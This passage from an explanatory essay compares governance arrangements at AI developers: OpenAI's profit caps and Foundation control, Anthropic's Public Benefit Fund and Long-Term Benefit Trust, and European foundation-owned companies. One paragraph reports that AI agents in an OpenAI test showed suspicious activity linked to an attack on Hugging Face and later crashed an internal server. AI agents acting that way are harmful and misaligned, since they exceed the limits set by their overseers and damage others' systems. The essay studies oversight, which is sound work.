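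A cap close to the stake's current value therefore makes investors wary of gambles in general. The effect on the public depends on which gambles the company faces. An AI developer's largest gains usually come from releasing a more capable model sooner, so the caution probably helps the public more than the lost safety features hurt it. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured either effect.

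OpenAI's investors also had less say than Weiss's shareholders. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, so investors could affect a release mainly by threatening to withhold money. The cap gave the nonprofit all the gains above the limit. Although its directors could not keep these gains, they could easily persuade themselves that more money for charity justified a faster release.

### How the caps loosened

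OpenAI's later investors accepted lower multiples, as the company had predicted. Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects the evidence. The post suggests thinking of OpenAI as a company that "tends to negotiate profit caps with investors". Microsoft's $92 billion target was about seven times its $13 billion investment, which fits Altman's remark. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the investments in court, saying they had "worked out well because we took the risk".

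Under the agreement disclosed at the trial, Microsoft's $92 billion limit would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Press reports in 2023 had described the same yearly increase for OpenAI's profit caps. Before inflation, the limit would be about $110 billion after one increase, $191 billion after four and $570 billion after ten.

There is a reasonable argument for raising the cap somewhat over time. Seven times the original stake is a return of about 48% a year if paid after five years, but only 10% a year if paid after twenty. A fixed multiple gives investors a lower annual return the longer they wait, so they might press the company to make money sooner. But 20% a year is a very generous increase. Once the increases began, the nonprofit could expect a surplus only if the investor's stake reached the limit quickly or kept growing faster than 20% a year.

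### What replaced the caps in October 2025

The reorganisation replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Fahrutdinov puts the value of Microsoft's 27% stake at $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
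| Staff and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Microsoft's new stake was already worth more than its old target, even with the target raised once by 20%. The comparison is rough because Microsoft previously had a claim on profits rather than ordinary shares, but it suggests why an investor would want the limit removed.

The Foundation gave up the surplus above the caps in exchange for a fixed share of the whole company, and it kept the right to appoint the directors. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If the old caps for investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, for example, and the nonprofit was paid only after them, it would have received nothing until they had received the full $1 trillion.

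| Total value for all owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these invented figures, the Foundation is better off with shares unless OpenAI becomes worth more than $1.35 trillion. If the caps had grown by 20% a year for ten years, that threshold would have been about $8.4 trillion. Loosening the caps had already taken away much of what the nonprofit later gave up.

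In 2019, though, OpenAI said that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. The caps were meant for that extreme case, in which a single company captures a large part of the world's wealth. In that case, the Foundation's 26% stake is a poor substitute for a cap. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold, but OpenAI did not say how many. The Foundation's stake will shrink if OpenAI sells new shares to others.

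The new terms do nothing for the other aim, weakening the profit motive. The remaining limit on Microsoft is the $38 billion ceiling on the revenue payments it receives from OpenAI. Fahrutdinov reports that the ceiling could save OpenAI about $97 billion by 2030 and is meant to make the company more attractive to future investors. Shareholders will receive most of that benefit.

### A promise that starts only with enormous profits

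A company can share extreme gains without capping any investor's return. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that an AI company promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become very large relative to the world economy. The rates would rise in steps as profits grew, like those of an income tax.

Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year. The company owes nothing on its first $100 billion of annual profit, 1% on the next $900 billion, and 20% on profits between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. On a profit of $2 trillion, it would pay $9 billion plus $200 billion, for a total of $209 billion, or about 10% of its profit.

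Investors should find this clause easier to accept than a cap, since most would never expect it to apply. They could still hold ordinary shares and keep most of an enormous gain. O'Keefe and colleagues thought directors of a Delaware company could lawfully sign such a clause, partly because it might win goodwill from staff and governments.

The promise is weak because it becomes expensive just when the company has the most money to fight it. The company could also move profits to an affiliate that had not signed, or report little profit for years while it reinvested everything and its share price rose sharply. A gift of shares avoids this last problem, because shares can gain value even when the company reports little profit.

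### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

In October, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would allow the board to add 2% five times, which could bring the Fund to 15%.

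The Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, Lichtenberg reported. They have the same claim on profits as the shares the public can buy, but no votes on general matters. At November's offer price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion. Anthropic suggested that the Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly. The money could help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, a problem to which the company had previously committed $200 million.

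Separately, each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, so at the offer price each pledge was worth about $16 billion and the seven together about $112 billion. Each founder would keep about $4 billion. A special voting share lets the founders keep control of the company's general shareholder vote however much they give away.

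EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the Fund and earlier pledges together cover roughly 20% of its shares. The Fund accounts for 5%, the founders' pledges for about 8%, and other people's pledges for about 7%. The total is not far below the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, but it is spread over many donors, who may choose different causes.

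These gifts do little to weaken the profit motive. A founder who keeps 20% of a fortune still gains from a higher share price, and so do the causes that will receive the rest.

### Which of these promises could the public rely on?

An arrangement binds a company only if someone else can enforce it or the money has already left the company's control.

| Arrangement | What makes it binding | How it could fail |
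|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit caps | Contracts with investors | OpenAI and its investors could agree to change them, and did |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | A separate nonprofit owns them and must use them for its mission | New share sales could dilute them |
| Windfall Clause | A contract, if another party has the right to enforce it | The company could keep its reported profits low or fight the claim |
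| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic has set the first 5% aside | Anthropic owns the Fund, and further additions are optional |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Mainly the founders' word and reputations | A founder could delay, or choose a cause that does the public little good |

The caps were legally binding on each investor, but the people with the most to gain from loosening them were parties to the contracts. The nonprofit was supposed to protect the interests of the public, which was not a party, but it agreed to the changes.

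Anthropic's Fund is weaker than its size suggests. It is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns, so in economic terms the shares still belong to the company, and other shareholders lose nothing until the Fund sells the shares or gives them away. An LLC's owner can normally rewrite its rules unless the LLC's agreement or another contract prevents it, so Anthropic may be able to reverse its commitment not to use the shares for lobbying or political giving. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money.

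American courts sometimes enforce a founder's promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has spent money relying on it. But usually nobody has a good legal claim to enforce a founder's general pledge to give wealth away.

Anthropic could make its gift much harder to reverse by transferring the Fund's shares to an independent charity. A state attorney general could then intervene if the charity misused them. Anthropic would lose some of its freedom to switch between forms of giving, which it says is why it chose an LLC over a charity.

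## A nonprofit parent: OpenAI and Europe's foundation-owned companies

When OpenAI removed its profit caps, its nonprofit kept the right to choose the company's directors. A nonprofit with that right can control a business even if others own most of it. Foundations in northern Europe have controlled large companies in this way for more than a century, so there is much more evidence on this arrangement than OpenAI's short history provides.

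### Control without most of the shares

A share normally gives its owner a portion of the profits and a vote in electing directors, but a charter can separate the two. Suppose a company issues 1,000 ordinary shares, which carry all the rights to profits, and one special share, whose holder alone appoints and removes the directors. A nonprofit that owned the special share and 20 ordinary ones would receive 2% of the profits but choose the whole board, which in turn would choose the chief executive.

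The power to replace directors is a slow way to influence any single decision. It lets the nonprofit remove directors who release a dangerous model, but not order them to hold the model back. Blocking a release requires a separate veto, which OpenAI's nonprofit also has.

### OpenAI's chain of control before October 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit used to own a management company, OpenAI GP, which had the legal power to run the for-profit LLC. Investors bought a right to capped profits but could not vote for directors. The nonprofit reportedly held a stake of only about 2% in November 2023, when its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days.

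The nonprofit's board had sole authority at the top of OpenAI's structure. The LLC had also promised to put the mission first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the group behind the earlier open letter, describes another safeguard. OpenAI had reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI at all.

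### What the Foundation controls now

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose the reorganisation. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or, with some exceptions, create new shares with the right to vote for directors. New investors can therefore reduce the Foundation's portion of the profits without weakening its right to appoint the board.

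Other shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation started with 26% of the shares, so if it opposed a removal, holders of about nine tenths of the other shares would have to support it. Microsoft, with 27%, could block the removal by siding with the Foundation. Even if the vote succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacement. Shareholders could use this right to punish a director who favoured an expensive precaution, but not to install their own board.

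The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds its veto on safety matters and reviews how the company develops and releases models. The committee can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even for a model within OpenAI's own risk limits. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

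On safety and security questions, the company's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other questions, they have the usual PBC duty to balance interests. In the earlier example of a six-month delay, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $2 billion cost to shareholders, which an ordinary PBC's board could weigh.

This duty is much stricter than the one Delaware's PBC law imposes, but it is still open to interpretation. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director could honestly believe that an early release would help millions of users, or that the $2 billion would pay for safety research. Both reasons concern the mission, so the rule seems to allow them.

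It is also unclear what counts as "safety and security". The term surely covers releasing a model that helps criminals break into computers, but less clearly covers a decision to lobby against a safety law. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering such lobbying. The contract that defines the committee's approval right is not public.

### Nine people on both boards

When OpenAI finished its reorganisation, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. If nobody left in the meantime, the Foundation then had eleven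 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation directors | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Company directors | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| People on both boards | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| People on the Foundation's board only | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Six of the Foundation's eleven directors would have to agree to replace the company's board, and at least four of those six would also be members of that board.

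Delaware and California both required some separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation needed at least two directors outside the company's board within a year, and Christiano's appointment met that condition. California's slightly different terms require one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. California would have little reason to insist on a current director, since an outsider is likely to be more independent than someone who has just left the company's board.

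OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. Overlap can also help directors learn about a problem at the company's meetings while there is still time to fix it, whereas a separate charity board might hear only what managers chose to tell it. However, Kolter and Christiano can get that information as observers, without owing any duty to the company's shareholders. If this arrangement works for two directors, OpenAI could extend it to several more.

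### The critics' case

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman.

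Not For Private Gain's objection applies even if no director is personally loyal to Altman, because a person on both boards owes a duty to the public in one role and partly to shareholders in the other. Even a conscientious director would struggle to keep the two apart. If most directors put the company first, the Foundation's power to appoint them mainly protects them from large investors and hostile takeovers. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the board itself judges whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

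The critics also argue that the duties themselves are weaker. The mission used to take priority in all of the company's decisions and now does so only on safety and security. The nonprofit has lost its right to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain also worries that the Foundation's warrant for extra shares, which pays out only if the share price grows by more than about 17% a year for fifteen years, could bias the safety committee towards speed. Still, the group called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's plan of December 2024, which would have ended the nonprofit's control.

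Some critics prefer an older American model. In the 1990s, nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies, and the proceeds went to new foundations. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, each foundation was governed separately from the company that its money came from. This solved the problem of divided loyalty, but making grants independently did not give the foundations control over how the insurers treated patients, and a charity meant to restrain a business needs both independence and control.

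### How the safety committee has used its power

The best evidence that the Foundation's veto matters is Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a September review of how well OpenAI had kept its promises.

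This answers part of Weissman's complaint. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A company that readily agrees to wait two weeks for a missing test result might still resist giving up $2 billion.

The attack on Hugging Face raised doubts about how much the committee is told before a release. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, but a veto over releases does little to help if the dangerous decision is to restart an internal test.

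The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation could probably fix this itself, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, but the remark is worrying because he leads the overseers.

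The choice of Christiano is a better sign. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A board that wanted only agreement would hardly have chosen someone with that view. Christiano also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify, but they cannot yet do so because the committee has not published its decisions.

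### Europe's foundation-owned companies

A European foundation, like an American nonprofit, has no owners. Founders of family businesses have often left a controlling stake to such a foundation, partly to keep the company independent after their deaths. Foundations control about a quarter of Denmark's hundred largest companies, through several legal arrangements.

| Company | Foundation's share of the company | Who holds the votes |
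|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk, Danish drug maker | About 28% | The foundation has about 77%, through ten-vote shares |
| Carlsberg, Danish brewer | About 30% | The foundation has about three quarters, through shares with extra votes |
| Bosch, German engineering company | About 94% | A separate trust has about 93% |
| Zeiss, German optics company | 100% | The foundation |

Bosch separates money from control most completely. Its charitable foundation receives nearly all the dividends but has no votes. A separate trust votes but owns almost none of the shares. The trust's members include experienced business people who know the company. These members resemble the disinterested overseers that some AI companies want, but their job is to keep Bosch strong and independent rather than to protect the public from its products.

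Zeiss comes closer to a company with a public mission. The physicist Ernst Abbe set up its foundation in 1889 and later wrote a statute that gave workers paid holidays and pensions and limited top salaries to a multiple of average pay. As owner, the foundation bound the business to rules that an ordinary investor might have dropped to save money. But those rules mainly benefited employees, who could see whether the company followed them, whereas the public cannot easily tell whether an AI developer has tested a model properly.

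### Survival, profits and risk

Economic theory gives reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to perform badly. Nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company does well, and no outsider can buy the company to replace poor managers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) describes how protection from shareholders can bring stability and keep managers focused on a purpose, but can also leave the business inefficient.

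Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent decades testing this expectation, mostly on Danish companies. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) covers the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and finds that the foundation-owned ones were about as profitable as the others and relied less on debt. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) covers companies listed in Copenhagen and again finds that foundation ownership did not hurt results, including risk-adjusted share returns.

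Lower debt makes a company safer but can make it look less profitable in good years. Suppose two companies each have assets of $100 million and pay 4% interest on their debts. Each company's assets earn $8 million in a good year and $1 million in a bad year.

| | $20 million of debt | $60 million of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' money in the company | $80 million | $40 million |
| Return to owners in a good year | 9% | 14% |
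| Return to owners in a bad year | 0.25% | −3.5% |

An owner who wants the company to last for generations may sensibly choose the first column. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundations held on to their companies longer than other owners did, and that these companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often quote a figure from this line of research, that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for forty years, compared with about 10% of others.

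The gap is probably larger than the effect of foundation ownership, because founders tend to donate companies that have already succeeded. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 startups, 100 reach the age of twenty and 60 reach forty. If founders gave companies to foundations only at twenty, 60% of foundation-owned companies would reach forty, against 6% of all startups, even if the foundations had no effect on survival. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing similar companies, but they cannot assign foundations to companies at random. The evidence that foundation ownership does not ruin a business is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps one survive.

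In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed better financially when there was more "managerial distance" between foundation and company, which depends partly on whether different people run the two. They suggest that a foundation board at some distance judges the business more as an outside owner would. Denmark's code of good practice for foundations likewise recommends that most of a foundation's directors not sit on the board of a company it controls. OpenAI's Foundation, with nine of eleven directors on both boards, would not meet that recommendation.

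This research supports the critics of overlapping boards only indirectly, because it measures profits. A distant board would probably also find it easier to refuse a risky release, if it could get accurate information about the model.

### When nonprofit control works

In *Is It Really About Purpose?* (2025), the legal scholars Ofer Eldar of Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School argue that the European record includes both nonprofits that own a business for its income and nonprofits that own one to change how it behaves. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg have owners of the first kind. The companies sell medicine and beer much as their competitors do, and their foundations spend the dividends on science and other charitable work.

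Control is relatively easy in that case because the foundation and the outside investors both want the company to earn money for many years. They may disagree about whether to pay out or reinvest the profit, but neither wants the company to turn away good business. The main danger is that a foundation becomes so absorbed in its company that it neglects its charitable work.

A nonprofit that controls a business for a social purpose has a harder job, because it wants the company to do things that ordinary owners would abandon. Eldar and Ørberg include fair trade and AI safety among such purposes. Outside investors are the greatest danger, since they lose money whenever the nonprofit insists on its mission. Eldar and Ørberg's example is OpenAI before the reorganisation, when it depended on Microsoft as both investor and commercial partner.

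Their longer article, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), suggests that the reorganisation moved OpenAI towards the income model, because the Foundation gained a large stake and a programme of grants. The safety committee and the mission-only rule belong to the other model, so OpenAI now combines the two. This gives the Foundation a conflict of interest. In the hypothetical release discussed in the case for novelty, its 26% stake would bring it $1.3 billion of the $5 billion gain, enough to fund a great deal of medical research. Its directors would have to turn down this money for their own charity to protect the public from a small chance of disaster.

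Eldar and Ørberg would regulate foundations that own businesses according to why they own them. They would require a foundation that owns a business for income to receive reasonable payments from it. They think a foundation that owns one for a social purpose needs stronger government supervision and disclosure, especially when there are outside investors. American tax law does little of this. It heavily taxes most private foundations that hold more than 20% of a business, but it leaves public charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit largely free to control companies. Eldar and Ørberg think American law puts too much weight on whether a nonprofit is independent of its founder and too little on whether it is independent of investors.

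### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed how quickly a foundation owner can act. Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, which had briefly made it Europe's most valuable company. Its American rival Eli Lilly then took much of the market, and by May 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen by more than half since the previous summer. The company announced that its chief executive would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive who chaired the Foundation, began attending board meetings as an observer.

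The Foundation and the company's board then disagreed about how many directors to replace. The board wanted to add some new members and keep others for continuity, while the Foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October the company announced that seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders would step down, including the chair, Helge Lund. On 14 November a shareholders' meeting elected the Foundation's candidates, with Sørensen as chair.

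The change took 24 days from the announcement. Investors who together owned about 72% of the company could not have stopped it, because the Foundation had about 77% of the votes. It is hard to call that control illusory. The Foundation could act against the company's directors partly because most of them did not also sit on the Foundation's board. At OpenAI, a similar move would require several directors to vote themselves off the company's board.

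But the Novo Nordisk Foundation was trying to make the company more competitive. It thought the old board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market, and most other shareholders also wanted sales to recover. An AI foundation would face a harder decision if removing a successful board for moving too fast meant a lower share price. The Novo Nordisk case provides no evidence about whether a foundation would remove a board in that situation.

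The change also brought the owner and the company closer, since the same person now chaired both. This may help in a crisis, when the owner wants fast decisions. But if the new strategy fails, the Foundation will be less able to judge it independently, because its own chair will have led the strategy.

### Keeping control while raising money

Many foundation-owned companies grew slowly and paid for expansion mainly from their profits. Thomsen and colleagues found that such companies tend to be patient and carry little debt. Leading AI developers would find it hard to do the same, because they need tens of billions of dollars before they know whether they will earn it back.

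European foundations have sometimes raised outside money without giving up control. Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation had to own more than half of the brewer's shares. It then changed its rules so that it needed a majority of the votes but only a quarter of the shares. The following year, Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, and the foundation kept control.

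Zeiss's foundation is not allowed to sell the parent company, but Zeiss could still raise money by selling part of a subsidiary. In 2016 ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing computer chips, agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that supplies its optics. ASML got a secure partner for expensive research, and Zeiss kept control of the subsidiary. Like Microsoft when it invested in OpenAI, ASML depended on the technology it was funding. But Zeiss was an established, profitable company and could have survived without the money.

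OpenAI's Class N shares should protect the Foundation's right to appoint directors in the same way. If the company sold 10% of itself in each of five funding rounds and the Foundation bought nothing, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to about 15%, but it would still choose the whole board. Removing directors against the Foundation's wishes would become a little easier, because it would take the votes of about 78% of the other shares instead of about 90%.

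A company can list on the stock market and remain under a foundation's control, as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg have. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing. The contract deserves closer attention than the Class N rights, because a charity's power to stop a listed company from selling its main product would be new to nearly all investors. Rights to appoint directors have a long record in Europe, and investors know how to price them.

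## A trust that elects the board: Anthropic

The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors have no financial stake in the company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it controls. Anthropic's trustees hold a single share, which pays no dividends and which they cannot sell. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in 2026, it also gave its founders a special share and its staff a separate class of shares, and what the trustees can do now depends on both.

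### The design of 2023

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, at the close of a funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company changed its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. The five trustees were to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

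Anthropic picked the first five trustees. They were Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board; Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND; and Neil "Buddy" Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who each ran a nonprofit.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by John Morley and other lawyers who worked on the design, explains that Class T would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The Trust would be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027. This gave investors who bought in 2023 some time to see how the trustees behaved before the directors they elected could outvote the others.

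The designers left several ways to change the arrangement. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained their majority, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. Lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance called this last power "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders. The required majority would grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

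The size of that majority affects how easily investors could abolish the Trust. If 60% of the votes were enough, a few large investors could do so the first time the Trust cost them money. If 90% were needed, one investor with a little over 10% could block them.

Anthropic must also warn the Trust before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the charter as it stood before the listing and gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto either, but a warning gives their directors time to object.

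### Whom the Trust has put on the board

By October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, and it had appointed four people.

| Director | Background | Appointed | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Head of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
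| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and former Trump White House official | February 2026 | On the safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drug maker Novartis | April 2026 | On the safety and risk committee |

Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the Trust, but loops worked out by elimination that the trustees must have made the appointment. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital.

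Narasimhan's arrival in April gave the Trust's directors four of the seven seats. Kreps left the following month, presumably over a conflict of interest, and the trustees had not replaced him when the company filed its prospectus in late October. The Trust's directors therefore held a majority for only a few weeks of those six months. For the rest, the board had three directors from the Trust and three from other shareholders, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trustees had the right to fill the seat, and by leaving it empty they gave up their majority on any question that divided the board.

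### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described its capital and governance structure as "novel" on the first page of the October prospectus. The company has five classes of common stock, and only Class A trades on the exchange.

| Class | Votes | Claim on profits | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | The public, the founders and other investors |
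| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the founders |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own |
| N | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund |
| T (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None | The Trust |

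The Trust takes no part in the "general vote", which covers most shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the Trust's majority of board seats as if they were parts of one vote. The Trust elects most of the board, and the founders normally decide the remaining elections and every general resolution.

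Class N shares carry no votes, which denies voting power to companies that both supply Anthropic and compete with it. If Google sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they convert to voting Class A shares. This slightly reduces the voting power of each existing Class A share but doesn't change the founders' 50.1%.

In August 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes for the first time. A month later, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change.

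A fixed percentage of the votes suits these founders better than the ten-vote shares that other technology companies use. The seven held about 9% of Anthropic after the flotation. If every share could vote, ten-vote shares would have given them about half the votes. After giving away the 80% they have pledged, they would hold less than 2% of the company, and ten-vote shares would give them only about 15% of the votes. Class F avoids this because its votes grow with everyone else's. If shareholders hold *V* Class A votes, the single Class F share carries *V* × 50.1 / 49.9, slightly more than *V*. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in how Class F votes. These founders would still have a good deal of money at stake, since the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the offer price.

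Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, who has been at Anthropic since it began, is not a member. A company spokesperson said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). But he appears to count as an employee for voting purposes.

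### The Trust removes a director without cause

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model now, but the trustees think it needs six more months of work. The trustees cannot order a delay, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop the company's decisions, but it can do so only if at least four of the seven directors agree.

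Three of the directors depend on the Trust alone for their seats. If one of them supported the early release, the trustees could remove that director without giving a reason and elect someone else. The founders' votes decide another three seats. The last seat belongs to a "designated" director, and the trustees do not always have the final say over it.

The fullest account of this rule is 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on a TechCrunch article. The Trust nominates the designated director, but the board's nominating committee can refuse the nominee. The committee can also refuse to let the trustees remove this director "without cause", meaning without an accusation of misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees decide by vote.

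| Whom the trustees want to remove | Nominating committee | Employees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the other three Trust directors | Has no say | Do not vote | Director leaves |
| Designated director, for misconduct | Has no say | Do not vote | Director leaves |
| Designated director, without cause | Agrees | Do not vote | Director leaves |
| Designated director, without cause | Refuses | Side with the trustees | Director leaves |
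| Designated director, without cause | Refuses | Side with the committee | Director stays |

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives a shorter account that leaves out the employees. In it, the committee must consent to any appointment or removal of this director. Ortutay also reports that the founders will probably control the committee.

In the dispute over the model, if the designated director sides with the founders, the board votes four to three for release. The trustees' only remedy is to replace that director. Removing the director would leave the board split three to three, so the trustees would still need a fourth director. The committee could refuse their new nominee and force a second employee vote, and the company might have released the model months before then.

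The founders cannot install a fourth director of their own either, since only the Trust can nominate one. If the two sides disagree, the deciding vote belongs to a director chosen by the trustees and accepted by either the founders' committee or the staff. That director is likely to be moderate and well liked by management, which may be good for the company in most years but doesn't much help trustees who want to stop something popular.

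The listing seems to have weakened the Trust's power to elect directors. Before the listing, the Trust reportedly elected four directors, and nothing in the charter let other shareholders overrule it. Now it is guaranteed only three. An unpublished agreement may already have limited its choice of the fourth, so the change could be smaller than it looks. Delaware law normally requires the holders of a class to approve a charter amendment that takes away the class's special rights. If Class T lost such a right, the trustees probably agreed to it.

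### Why let employees decide?

Class E gives employees votes but no financial rights. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic planned to use the class for tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

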